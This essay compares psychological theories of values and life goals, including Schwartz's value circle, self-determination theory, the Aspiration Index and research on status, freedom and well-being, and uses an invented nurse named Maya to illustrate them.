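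Researchers can distinguish fewer values with shorter questionnaires. The European Social Survey measures values with only 21 questions, and Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) note in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that studies using this version could tell only seven values apart.

### Is anything missing from the circle?

Schwartz says that nobody can test definitively whether his list is complete, but he cites one check in which researchers in 18 countries added values important in their own culture that they thought the survey might have missed. Before looking at the answers, they assigned each addition to whichever of the ten values it seemed to express. The additions correlated with those values as expected, and no eleventh value appeared.

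That result is useful evidence against the worry that the list reflects only the cultures where Schwartz began, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Each new item was assigned to one of the ten values from the start, and an item can correlate with security without being a kind of security. The check also didn't turn up face or humility, which Schwartz and his colleagues later decided were distinct enough to name. On the 2021 maps, these two fill what Schwartz and Cieciuch call large gaps on either side of the conservation values, so the original ten didn't cover the whole circle.

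Health still has no settled place among Schwartz's values. He had classed it under personal security, but in 45 per cent of 255 earlier samples it appeared in a distant part of the map. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that health is probably a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures, and they left it out of the nineteen. The omission may be acceptable in a theory of how values conflict, since health helps with almost everything and conflicts with little, but it is more serious for anyone who wants to use the list to judge a life.

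The Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia proposed a different classification, the *functional theory*, which Gouveia, Milfont and Vione tested in Brazil. It holds that values have two functions, guiding what people do and expressing what they need. The goals that guide people can be personal, social or "central", meaning both personal and social. The needs concern either survival or thriving. Combining the three kinds of goal with the two kinds of need gives six types of value, with three values in each.

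| | Personal goals | Central goals | Social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thriving** | *Excitement:* emotion, pleasure, sexuality | *Suprapersonal:* beauty, knowledge, maturity | *Interactive:* affection, belonging, support |
| **Survival** | *Promotion:* power, prestige, success | *Existence:* health, survival, personal stability | *Normative:* obedience, religiosity, tradition |

Gouveia's scheme has an obvious place for health but none for freedom, which for Maya would be a worse omission. It is simpler than Schwartz's and makes the link between values and needs explicit. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) tested questionnaires for both theories. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability ran from 0.59 to 0.87 for Schwartz's nineteen values and from 0.56 to 0.69 for Gouveia's six types. Both questionnaires have three questions per category,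 so the length of the scales doesn't explain the difference, but the kind of question might. All three of Schwartz's questions for the nature value are about nature, while Gouveia's suprapersonal type asks about beauty, knowledge and maturity, and someone can easily care about one of these and not the others. Schwartz's higher figures therefore show that his categories are narrower, but not that they are the right ones.

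### Does the circle describe one person?

Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts within one person, for whom acting on one value gets in the way of another. But the correlations behind the maps compare different people, and a pattern across people can differ from the pattern within one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they've had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, people who prize freedom may tend to care less about security, but this doesn't mean that a person has to give up security to become freer.

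Ingwer Borg and Anat Bardi, working with Schwartz, looked for the circle in individuals' answers. They used a method called *unfolding*, which puts people and values on the same map. Each person is a point, placed close to the values she rates as important and far from the ones she doesn't. The method doesn't require the values to form a circle. If they do, each person's ratings have to rise and fall around it. Someone next to self-direction, for example, should rate stimulation and universalism fairly highly too, and security low.

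They analysed five samples described in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016): two groups of British students, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. The values formed a circle in every sample, largely in the expected order, and the map represented most individuals well.

This result calls for caution because the fit depends on the constant used to convert ratings into distances. The method subtracts each rating from this constant, so with a constant of 6, a rating of 6 becomes a distance of 0 and a rating of 2 becomes a distance of 4. Borg and Bardi point out that a larger constant makes all the distances more alike. A very large one gives a perfect fit for any ratings, with the values in a neat ring and all the people bunched in the middle. The first analysis used ratings expressed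 relative to each person's own average, for which there is no obvious constant.

Borg and Bardi therefore repeated the work with the original ratings, where the top of the scale is the natural choice. The map now needed three dimensions, but the circle still lay in a plane within it. The extra dimension corresponded to how highly a person rated values in general. This makes it unlikely that the constant produced the circle.

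So the circle describes how most people's priorities fit together, as well as how people differ, but it needn't describe everyone. If Maya gives both freedom and security a 6, no point on a flat map is close to both. The best compromise is somewhere in the middle, at a similar distance from every value, which would wrongly represent her as having no strong priorities.

Unfolding also relies on what people say is important, usually in a single sitting, so it doesn't show that they experience conflicts when they act. For that, researchers need to know what people are doing from one moment to the next. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues were the first to study Schwartz's claim about behaviour directly. They distinguish *value traits*, which guide a person over time and across situations, from *value states*, which guide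 a single act. Their 374 participants reported on 13,873 acts in daily life, about 37 each. If the circle comes from real conflicts, an act that expresses self-direction should rarely express conformity as well.

Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, argue that researchers had simplified the problem by testing the circle mostly between people and on general preferences. They distinguish four structures, because both traits and states can vary between people and within one person, and each structure needs its own interpretation. For instance, the structure of differences in people's general priorities needn't match the structure of changes in one person's concerns from day to day.

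The circle is a good guide to where Maya's values might conflict, but whether they do depends on her options. If a local clinic offered her a salaried post with control over her hours, she could have more freedom without losing any security, even though the two values are on opposite sides of the circle.

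## Psychological needs and intrinsic and extrinsic life goals

Schwartz's circle shows where Maya's values may conflict, but not whether some would serve her better than others. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed *self-determination theory*, which ranks goals by their effects. It predicts that people who mainly pursue money, fame or good looks will tend to be worse off than people who mainly pursue growth, relationships, community and health, regardless of which goals they prefer.

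### From goals to needs to well-being

The theory starts from three psychological needs that Deci and Ryan regard as universal. *Autonomy* means acting willingly, with the sense that one's actions are one's own. *Competence* means being able to do things effectively, and *relatedness* means being close to other people. Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. Maya can follow a strict hospital protocol autonomously if she agrees with it, and she could lack autonomy in her own practice if debts forced her to take on work she didn't believe in.

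The theory proposes that a person's life goals affect how she spends her time, which affects how far her needs are met and therefore how well she feels and functions. *Intrinsic goals*, such as close relationships, tend to satisfy needs directly. Someone who wants good friendships spends time with friends, so she gets some relatedness from pursuing the goal. *Extrinsic goals*, such as wealth, fame and an attractive image, depend on rewards or other people's approval and are usually a means to something else.

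*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why extrinsic goals might do harm. People judge their wealth, fame and looks by comparison, and as they gain more, they compare themselves with people who have more still, so the goal keeps moving away. Extrinsic goals can also crowd out intrinsic ones. If Maya took extra weekend shifts for the money, she might see even less of her friends.

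For this second reason, the theory predicts harm when people put money, fame or image ahead of the goals that meet their needs. It does not treat wanting money as bad in itself.

### How the Aspiration Index measures goals

Most research on these claims uses the *Aspiration Index*, a questionnaire that Ryan and Tim Kasser first published in 1993. It lists goals as statements about the future, such as "I will be financially successful", and people rate each one, often from 1 to 9. In *An Overview of the Aspiration Index*, Kasser (2019) recommends wording for several ratings, including how important a goal is, how likely the person is to attain it, and how much of it she has achieved so far. A person's ratings of the same goal can differ widely. For example, Maya might give financial success a 6 for importance, a 7 for likelihood and a 3 for what she has achieved.

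Kasser notes that almost all researchers who use the index look at how a person rates one kind of goal relative to the others. In this invented example, Maya and a colleague each rate the importance of three extrinsic goals and four intrinsic ones.

| | Average for extrinsic goals | Average for intrinsic goals | Average for all seven | Relative extrinsic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 7 | 6.14 | −1.14 |
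| Her colleague | 5 | 3 | 3.86 | +1.14 |

The relative score is the average for the extrinsic goals (wealth, fame and image) minus the average for all seven goals. The two nurses value the extrinsic goals to the same degree, but Maya rates them below her other goals, while her colleague rates them above the rest. Self-determination theory therefore predicts that the colleague will have lower well-being.

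### A map of eleven goals

Early versions of the index covered only a few goals and were not designed as a complete taxonomy. Grouzet, Kasser and colleagues (2005), in *The Structure of Goal Contents Across 15 Cultures*, extended the list to 57 goals in eleven categories and collected ratings from 1,854 university students in 15 cultures, including Egypt, India, Romania, Colombia and South Korea. They dropped ten goals because students' ratings of them weren't consistent enough with their ratings of the other goals in the same category.

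They then used multidimensional scaling, the method behind Schwartz's maps. A single line fit the data badly, with a stress (a measure of misfit) of 0.40. A flat map reduced this to 0.10, and a third dimension only to 0.05. One direction on the flat map ran from intrinsic to extrinsic goals, and the other from *self-transcendent* goals, which reach beyond the person, to *physical* ones, which concern the body and its comforts. This table shows roughly where the eleven categories fell.

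| | Intrinsic | Neither | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-transcendent** | Community feeling (improving the world) | Spirituality | Conformity (fitting in) |
| **In between** | Self-acceptance (feeling competent and autonomous), affiliation (good relationships) | | Popularity, image |
| **Physical** | Physical health, safety | Hedonism (sensual pleasure) | Financial success |

Schwartz's circle places security near power, which suggested that safety would be an extrinsic goal, whereas Maslow's account of basic needs suggested that it would be intrinsic. Safety turned out to be intrinsic. Conformity is close to benevolence on Schwartz's circle, but here it grouped with popularity and image, far from good relationships. Neither result is a serious problem for Schwartz, because the questions differ. The safety items in the Aspiration Index concern threats to one's own body, while Schwartz's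 security also includes a stable society.

The evidence for the map is fairly good, but it comes from a narrow group of people, even though they were drawn from 15 cultures. Their average age was 21, and 93 per cent were single, so few had a family to support. When Górnik-Durose and Jach tried to confirm the map in nine Polish samples, in *The Structure of Goal Contents Revisited*, it fitted rather poorly. A later analysis found that three groups of goals described the Polish answers better.

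In *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis*, Martela, Bradshaw and Ryan (2019) tested thirteen goals in online samples of 196 and 341 US adults. Nine came from the eleven categories above, and four were new. As they had predicted, self-expression and mastery grouped with the intrinsic goals, while power and *social adherence* (making sure one isn't left out) grouped with the extrinsic ones. So the divide between intrinsic and extrinsic goals doesn't depend on which goals researchers chose in the 1990s.

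### What 105 studies found about well-being

To study whether intrinsic goals are better for people, which a map of goals can't show, researchers correlate goal ratings with measures of well-being, such as life satisfaction and vitality, and of ill-being, such as anxiety and depression. Bradshaw and colleagues combined 1,808 such correlations from 105 studies with 70,110 participants. The number of studies behind each result is in brackets.

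| | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic goals | 0.24 (95) | −0.11 (44) |
| Extrinsic goals, plain ratings | 0.07 (67) | 0.07 (31) |
| Extrinsic goals, relative to all goals | −0.22 (14) | 0.23 (7) |

People who rated intrinsic goals highly tended to be psychologically better off. How highly people rated extrinsic goals, considered alone, made almost no difference. But people who rated extrinsic goals highly compared with their other goals tended to be worse off, as the theory predicts. These relative results rest on far less evidence than the others, with only 2,216 participants for well-being and 966 for ill-being.

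Bradshaw and colleagues' claim that putting extrinsic goals first is universally harmful is too strong. Thirteen of the fourteen studies behind the figure of −0.22 included North American samples, and none came from Western Europe, Africa or South America. The true correlation also seems to vary a lot between studies. If it follows a bell curve, their estimate of the spread implies that it would be zero or positive in roughly one study in eight.

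### What a correlation of −0.22 means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, which is about 5 per cent here. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with a stronger extrinsic focus than the typical person will have lower well-being than the typical person, and 43 will have higher.

Maya's relative score would therefore be a poor guide to her well-being. It would shift the best guess slightly and leave a range of likely values only about 2 per cent narrower than the full range found among people like her. Asking her a single question about how she has been feeling would be far more informative.

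Correlations of this size are typical in psychology, and Bradshaw and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over many people. That is a good reason for schools and employers to consider which goals they encourage, but a much weaker reason to tell an individual nurse that her goals are wrong.

### Do extrinsic goals cause the harm?

The relative score makes it hard to tell whether extrinsic goals do harm or intrinsic goals do good. Maya's colleague cares no more about wealth, fame and image than Maya does, and has a high relative score only because she cares less about growth, relationships, community and health. When researchers calculate the score by subtraction, as in the example, it is always a fixed fraction of the gap between the extrinsic and intrinsic averages (four sevenths, with three extrinsic and four intrinsic goals).

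The combined results show how much this matters. Suppose that extrinsic goals had no connection with well-being at all. Intrinsic goals correlate with well-being at 0.24, and intrinsic and extrinsic goals correlate with each other at 0.24. If ratings of both kinds of goal are equally spread out, the gap between them would still correlate with well-being at

(0 − 0.24) ÷ √(2 − 2 × 0.24) ≈ −0.19

which is close to the −0.22 that Bradshaw and colleagues report. Using the actual correlation of 0.07 for extrinsic goals gives −0.14. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that much of the apparent harm of extrinsic goals is really the missing benefit of intrinsic ones.

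Martela and colleagues provide a more direct test because they also analysed the two kinds of goal together. With extrinsic goals held constant, people who rated intrinsic goals highly did better on all four measures of well-being in both samples. With intrinsic goals held constant, extrinsic goals were mostly unrelated to well-being or ill-being. The only relation that appeared in both samples was that people with stronger extrinsic goals felt more energetic.

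Money may be an exception, because financial success had the clearest negative link with well-being of the thirteen goals once the researchers controlled for how highly people rated the others (−0.35 in one sample and −0.30 in the other). Power had no consistent link with well-being or ill-being. In the larger set of studies, however, wealth's link with well-being was no worse than that of fame or image.

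The theory's categories also don't perfectly match the effects of individual goals. Spirituality, which belongs to neither category, was associated with higher well-being in both of Martela's samples. Safety grouped with the intrinsic goals, but its only consistent link was to lower stress. The researchers explain that people notice the need for safety mainly when they are under threat. That seems right, but it means we can't tell from a goal's position on the map alone whether pursuing it will make someone happier.

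#### Why plain ratings of extrinsic goals look better

Without such controls, most of the extrinsic goals in the 2019 study correlated positively with well-being. In the larger sample, for example, the correlations with pleasant feelings were 0.19 for power, 0.22 for popularity and 0.25 for social adherence. The correlations for intrinsic goals were higher, at 0.27 to 0.37, but these results give little reason to think that wanting to be popular is bad for people.

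One plausible explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything on a questionnaire, including their goals and their happiness. If so, researchers are right to use relative scores, which correct for this habit. Another explanation is that having goals of any kind is good for people, as Bradshaw and colleagues argue. Relative scores would then also remove a real benefit of extrinsic goals, and wanting to be rich might be better for someone than having no strong ambitions. Both explanations could be true, and a single set of questionnaire answers can't distinguish between them.

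### Which comes first, the goals or the unhappiness?

Correlations don't show whether goals affect well-being. Unhappy people may turn to money and status in the hope of feeling better, and a third factor, such as growing up poor, could lead to both materialism and distress. Of the 105 studies, only 12 followed people over time, and only one of those tried to change participants' goals. In that experiment, by Lekes and colleagues, participants learned about the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic goals and reflected on their own intrinsic goals each week for four weeks. Their well-being rose more than that of a comparison group who did other exercises. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single study and doesn't show that extrinsic goals reduce well-being.

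Bradshaw and colleagues think that people's goals and well-being probably affect each other, and that the direction of cause isn't crucial because improving either should improve the other. This follows only if the effect does run both ways. If unhappiness leads people to chase money but chasing money doesn't make them unhappy, persuading Maya to care less about her income won't make her happier.

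The evidence that goals affect well-being through the satisfaction of needs is partly circular. Many of the studies counted need satisfaction as a measure of well-being, although in the theory it is a cause of well-being. The intrinsic goal of self-acceptance is also defined as feeling competent and autonomous. Someone who reports attaining this goal is almost reporting that two of her needs are met, so it isn't surprising that people who have attained their intrinsic goals score well on such measures.

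#### Does reaching an extrinsic goal help?

What a person has attained matters at least as much as what she wants when judging her success. The best-known study on this, by Niemiec and colleagues, surveyed American college graduates about one year after graduation and again a year later. Those with extrinsic goals were as likely to achieve them as those with intrinsic goals, but only achieving intrinsic goals improved well-being. According to *Goals Values and Aspirations*, a summary on the self-determination theory website, attaining extrinsic goals was associated with more symptoms of ill-being.

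In the combined studies, people who said they had already attained extrinsic goals had somewhat higher well-being (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly lower ill-being (−0.07). Relative scores for attainment again gave a correlation of −0.22, but from only two studies. The combined results may be less discouraging than Niemiec's because most of the studies measured attainment and well-being at the same time, so they can't show whether people felt better after succeeding. Niemiec's study could show this, but it covered only one year at the start of adult life, when few people have had time to become rich or famous.

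### Do the same values suit everyone everywhere?

Some researchers doubt that any goal is good or bad for everyone, and argue that well-being depends on the fit between a person's values and her surroundings. Lilach Sagiv and Schwartz (2000), in *Value Priorities and Subjective Well-Being*, give three reasons why fit should help. People whose values match those of the people around them get more chances to act on their values, meet more approval and less criticism, and feel less torn between their own values and the ones they are expected to hold. Sagiv and Schwartz compared business students with psychology students and found that the values associated with well-being differed between the two departments. Valuing power, for instance, was associated with higher well-being among the business students but not among the psychology students.

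The effects of values on well-being also seem to differ between countries. Florencia Sortheix and Schwartz (2017), in *Values that Underlie and Undermine Well-Being*, analysed survey data from more than 120,000 people, mostly in Europe. Overall, people who valued openness to change were more satisfied with life and those who valued conservation were less satisfied, but how strongly values were linked to well-being depended on how egalitarian the country's culture was.

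Research with the Aspiration Index has found a similar pattern. Plain ratings of extrinsic goals correlated with well-being at 0.15 in Eastern Europe and 0.03 in North America. Defenders of the theory reply that only relative scores test its claim. But Frost and Frost used relative scores and found that a focus on extrinsic goals went with lower well-being in an American sample and not in a Romanian one. A later Romanian study found that people who put wealth first were more satisfied with life. Bradshaw and colleagues detected no difference between regions in the relative results, but they had only two studies from Eastern Europe. The average correlation in those two was −0.13, with a margin of error from −0.31 to 0.06, which is compatible with a stronger negative correlation than the American one or with none.

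The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because everyone could have the same three needs even if the goals that meet them differ from place to place. Where wages are low and public services unreliable, earning more may be the main way for people to gain control over their lives and look after their families. The theory would then be right about needs, but its fixed list of good and bad goals would be wrong for some people. For Maya, this means looking at the particular workplaces she is choosing between. Her concern for patients would be an asset in her own practice but could make her miserable in a clinic that rewards staff for seeing as many people as possible.

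### Wanting a goal for one's own reasons

The Aspiration Index classifies goals by their content, so wealth counts as extrinsic even if someone wants the money to fund a free clinic. In *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being* (1999), Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot look instead at why people pursue their goals. They call a goal *self-concordant* if it fits the person's own interests and convictions.

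Sheldon and Elliot asked students to list their personal goals and rate four possible reasons for pursuing each: outside pressure, avoidance of guilt or shame, belief in the goal's importance, and enjoyment. They scored each goal by adding the ratings for belief and enjoyment and subtracting those for pressure and guilt. Here are invented ratings, from 1 to 9, for two of Maya's goals.

| | Pressure | Guilt or shame | Belief | Enjoyment | Self-concordance |
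|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming ward manager | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 − 12 = −6 |
| Opening her own practice | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 − 4 = +11 |

Maya wants to be ward manager mainly because she would be ashamed to stay behind her old classmate. According to Sheldon and Elliot's model, she is likely to put less effort into the goal as the months go by, which makes her less likely to reach it. The model also predicts that she will benefit less if she does reach it, because her work towards it will have done little to meet her needs. Their results, from students they followed over time, supported both predictions. In a later study of first-year students, Sheldon and Linda Houser-Marko (2001) found that success with self-concordant goals in one semester led students to choose more self-concordant goals for the next.

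This research has its own weaknesses. The participants were mostly students who reported their own effort and progress, and people may convince themselves that they believe in a goal because it is going well. Researchers cannot randomly assign people goals they truly care about, but they could try to help people choose such goals and test whether those people benefit.

Self-concordance might explain the apparent effects of goal content, if people usually pursue money and fame because they feel pressured to. The Aspiration Index could help test this, since its optional rating covers how free or forced people feel in pursuing each goal. But Kasser knows of only one sample that has completed this rating, and of no published results. The best evidence comes from other questionnaires. Sheldon, Ryan, Deci and Kasser (2004), in *The Independent Effects of Goal Contents and Motives on Well-Being*,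 found that both what people pursued and why they pursued it were related to their well-being. All four helped develop the theory that predicts this result, so replications by other teams would be especially useful.

If both matter, Maya's wish for a higher income could be good or bad for her. It is more likely to be good if she wants the money for something she believes in and still has time for her friends, and less likely if she mainly wants to earn more than her classmate. She would give the same answer in both cases on a questionnaire that only measures how important financial success is to her.

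## Status, freedom, joy and security compared across the models

Maya wants status, freedom, joy and security. These fall under different categories in different models, and some models have no category for one or two of them.

| | Maslow | Schwartz | Self-determination theory | Talevich and colleagues (most detailed clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Esteem | Power, achievement, and face in the list of nineteen | Not a need; fame, popularity and image are extrinsic goals | Respected, Liked, Better than Others, Leadership, Control of Others, Occupational Success |
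| **Freedom** | Esteem | Self-direction | Autonomy, one of three needs | Confidence & Autonomy, Financial Freedom |
| **Joy** | No need of its own | Hedonism, and partly stimulation | Not a need; part of well-being | Happiness, Enjoy Life |
| **Security** | Safety | Security | Not a need; safety is a goal that groups with the intrinsic ones | Stability & Safety, Money & Wealth, Avoid Harm, Avoid Stress & Anxiety |

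The last column shows that a single word can cover different motives. Maya uses "security" to mean having the rent covered. The people who sorted motives for Talevich and colleagues put "being able to meet my financial needs" under Agency, with making a lot of money, but put "feeling safe and secure" under Communion, with being taken care of and avoiding change. Maya uses "joy" to mean liking her working days. The closest motive, "having work I really like", is grouped with having a good job and being successful in it, rather than in either of the two joy clusters.

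Freedom isn't among the 161 motives. The nearest are being independent, being in full control of one's life and following one's own guidelines. The researchers named one cluster Financial Freedom, but it contains just two motives, buying things one wants and having an easy life, which sound more like comfort.

### Status: respect or power?

Schwartz groups status and control over others under power. Chierchia and colleagues likewise describe a single motive for power or status, the desire to be strong and influence others. But in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) argue that the two are different. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. People defer to the powerful, by contrast, because they have to. For example, Maya's ward manager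 can change her shifts whether or not anyone admires him, while the nurse whom everyone asks for advice may have no authority.

Anderson and colleagues also separate status from being liked, since people can love a friend without looking up to her. They separate it from income and education too. Wealth brings status only among people who are less wealthy and care about wealth. In a university research group studied in the 1950s, technical skill, not income, determined who had status. The same person can therefore have high status at work and low status at home.

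If they are right, Maya's wish for her colleagues' admiration has little to do with power. The people who sorted the motives seem to have agreed, because they put "being respected by others" next to "having other people trust you", among the moral virtues and far from controlling others. The closest of Schwartz's values is probably achievement, although it is more about succeeding than being admired.

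Evolutionary accounts tend to treat status as basic. Aunger and colleagues define their Status motive as seeking esteem and respect from others, and *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* also counts status among the fundamental motives. Deci and Ryan do not include status among their three needs. To test whether status is a fundamental motive, Anderson and colleagues took four criteria for such motives from earlier theories, derived nine hypotheses from them and reviewed the evidence. This table gives one of their findings for each criterion.

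| A fundamental motive should | Evidence on status |
|---|---|
| affect lasting well-being and health, beyond a passing mood | Status in friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods predicted subjective well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45 |
| drive many kinds of behaviour | In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a higher-status job title |
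| be an end in itself | Status predicted well-being even after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt |
| appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities | Feeling respected went with higher well-being in every region of a 123-country survey |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria. The third is the most disputed, because some psychologists think people seek status only to belong. They reply that people protect their status in ways that do little to help them belong. For instance, people avoid asking for help and try not to look conformist, even though people tend to like those who are similar to them. This is a good argument, because if Maya wanted only to be liked, she'd have no reason to hide that she needed help with a difficult dressing.

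The evidence on lasting well-being is more mixed. One study followed business students into their first jobs and found that their well-being rose or fell with their status in the new group. In an experiment, people who imagined meeting someone of low standing felt higher in status and reported higher well-being than those who imagined someone of high standing. Two later studies in *Status and subjective well-being* also found that status affects well-being. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the link exists only because happy people attract more admiration. But an imagined meeting can't show that the effect lasts, as the first criterion requires.

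Some of the other evidence measures things related to status rather than status itself. The 123-country survey measured whether people felt treated with respect and proud of something. This differs from status because a hospital can treat all its nurses with respect, but they can't all be more admired than the rest. Other studies used rank within an organisation, which, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, usually brings power as well. The case that people suffer when others look down on them is therefore stronger than the case that they need to be near the top.

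People's stated preferences fit this reading fairly well. In one study, 88 per cent of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in a laboratory group, but only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top of groups they actually belonged to. Anderson and colleagues argue that people choose a lower rank when they think the group expects it of them. Their fourth criterion also allows people to differ in how strongly they want status, so status could be fundamental and still come last among Maya's priorities.

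Self-determination theory seems to contradict this, because it counts fame and popularity among the goals that do people little good. Anderson and colleagues object that studies of extrinsic goals often combine status with money, power and good looks, so averaging could hide a real benefit of status. A simpler explanation for the apparent conflict is that their evidence is mostly about having status, whereas most research on extrinsic goals is about wanting such things. Respect could be good for people even if craving it isn't. Craving it may not even help people get it, since *Be careful what you wish for* reports that people give less status to those who seem to want it. Maya might win more admiration by opening a practice for her patients' sake than by opening one to impress her old classmate.

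### Freedom: a value, a need or a set of options

Schwartz treats freedom as a value that a person may rank first or last, while Deci and Ryan treat autonomy as a need that everyone has, including people who never think about it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum take a third view, the *capability approach*. Sen began developing it in the 1980s as an alternative to the usual economic measures of welfare. A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In this view, a person's freedom depends on which lives she could actually lead, regardless of which one she chooses or how she feels about it.

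The three accounts can give different results for the same person. Suppose Maya opens her practice with a bank loan. A year later she sets her own hours and methods, which is what she meant by freedom, so by her own values she has succeeded. But the repayments have pushed her into selling cosmetic treatments she doesn't believe in, so her need for autonomy is unmet. She feels trapped, and she stays because she would be ashamed to give up. Yet she has a wide range of options, since the hospital has kept her old post open and two clinics would hire her tomorrow.

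An older colleague on the ward has the opposite problem. She ranks freedom near the bottom of her values and follows the ward's protocols willingly, but no other hospital is within reach, so she couldn't leave if the next manager made the job unbearable. Neither a values survey nor a questionnaire about autonomy would reveal this, so someone would have to ask about her options.

The colleague may rank freedom low because she has had few options. Schwartz writes that people typically give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to those they can't. People whose jobs allow them to make choices, for example, come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. If she had spent thirty years in a job with more discretion, she might now rank freedom higher. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a life only by the person's own priorities, because people who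 have lost hope of something would appear not to miss it.

The capability approach avoids that problem, but options are hard to measure because they concern what would happen if the person tried. They also differ in worth (a dozen job offers that Maya would never accept add little to her life), so someone has to decide which ones matter. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, while Sen declines to fix a list, partly because people differ in what they need for a fulfilling life.

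Some classifications define autonomy much more broadly. A table in *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* places freedom, independence, social power and obedience under it. The grouping has some logic because all four concern who makes decisions, but a high score in that category could describe a person who runs her own life, runs other people's lives, or does as she is told.

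### Joy as a value, a feeling and a by-product

Joy appears in Schwartz's list as hedonism. The hedonism rating measures how much someone cares about pleasure, not how much of it they get, so a person could rate pleasure as unimportant and still look forward to work every morning.

Most well-being researchers treat joy as part of the result they measure. Subjective well-being consists of satisfaction with life, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. Talevich and colleagues note that the psychologist Martin Seligman's broader account includes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. An assessor who scored Maya on joy as one of her values and then added a score for her well-being would count her joy twice.

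Joy can also be a by-product of other activities. Talevich and colleagues point to Aristotle, who held that happiness is the highest aim and that people reach it by doing things well. People can get some pleasures directly, though. If Maya wants a better lunch, she can buy one. But if she wants to enjoy her consultations, she needs to improve them, perhaps with longer appointments or less paperwork. Telling her to have more joy wouldn't help, although her enjoyment is still good evidence that something is going well.

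This makes joy different from her other three concerns. She can plan for a steady income or control over her hours, and she can at least earn her colleagues' respect, but she mostly finds out afterwards whether she enjoys the result.

### Security and the order of needs

Safety comes early in Maslow's order of needs, while Schwartz treats security as one value among others. Schwartz also reports that, unlike with most values, people care more about security and material well-being when they can't attain them, and less when they attain them easily. People living through economic hardship and social upheaval, for instance, give more importance to power and security than those who live in comfort. He suggests that Maslow's distinction between deficit needs and growth needs could explain why these values differ from the others.

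A low rating means different things for different values. Maya, who has had a salary for ten years, may rate security low because she has plenty of it. Her colleague, who has very little freedom, may rate it low for that reason.

Evolutionary lists divide security by the kind of danger. Aunger and colleagues list a Fear motive for avoiding attacks and accidents, a Disgust motive for avoiding infection, and a Hoard motive for always being prepared with what one needs. Maya's concern about the rent is closest to Hoard and has little to do with fear.

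#### What the survey of 123 countries found

The finding on respect comes from *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), in which the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested theories of need using Gallup World Poll data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. The poll asked people about money, food, shelter, safety, social support, respect, self-direction and mastery, and about their pleasant and unpleasant emotions. People also rated their own lives on a scale from worst to best.

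According to the University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*, people across the world tended to be happier if their needs were met. But the order in which they met those needs made little difference to how much each one contributed to their happiness. People could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were not completely met. Diener still called Maslow's theory "largely correct", because the needs Maslow listed seem to matter everywhere.

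This is good evidence against a strict version of the hierarchy, in which friendship or respect does little for people until they are fed and safe. It is a less direct test of Maslow's original claim, which was about what people *want* most. A survey of what people have and how happy they are can't show that. A hungry person may enjoy her friends' company and still want food more.

Tay and Diener also found that money, food and shelter were more closely related to how people rated their lives overall, while social support, respect, autonomy and mastery were more closely related to their everyday feelings. If the same is true of Maya, opening her practice could lower her overall rating of her life because she would earn less, but make her days more pleasant because she would have more freedom and respect. An assessor would need to ask about both to see the full effect.

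These are only correlations, and cheerful people may find it easier to make friends and earn respect. The survey also found that people rated their own lives more highly when others in their society had their needs met. Some of the benefit Maya gets from security therefore depends on conditions that neither job would change.

### What the four words leave out

Even on a generous reading, Maya's four words cover only fourteen of the 44 detailed clusters in Talevich and colleagues' tree. The other thirty include close friendship, emotional intimacy, family life, care for others, health, religion and mastery. On Schwartz's circle, status, freedom and joy belong to self-enhancement and openness to change, and security belongs to conservation. None of the four belongs to self-transcendence, the quarter that concerns other people's welfare.

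People in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups typically rated caring for those close to them far above dominance. A list that includes status but leaves out care is therefore a poor summary of what most people want, even if status means admiration rather than dominance.

Close relationships and care for others also need separate categories. Chierchia and colleagues note that many psychologists distinguish affiliation (the need to be liked or to belong) from care (accepting and nourishing others). Maya could be devoted to her patients but have no close friends, or the reverse.

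Talevich and colleagues describe an older list, the four aims of life in Hindu thought. Three of them roughly match Maya's four words. *Kama* (desire, love and sensual pleasure) matches joy, and *artha* (wealth, prosperity and glory) matches status and material security. *Moksha* (liberation from the cycle of rebirth) matches freedom, though it is much more demanding than setting one's own hours. The fourth aim, *dharma* (duty and virtue), has no counterpart among Maya's words.

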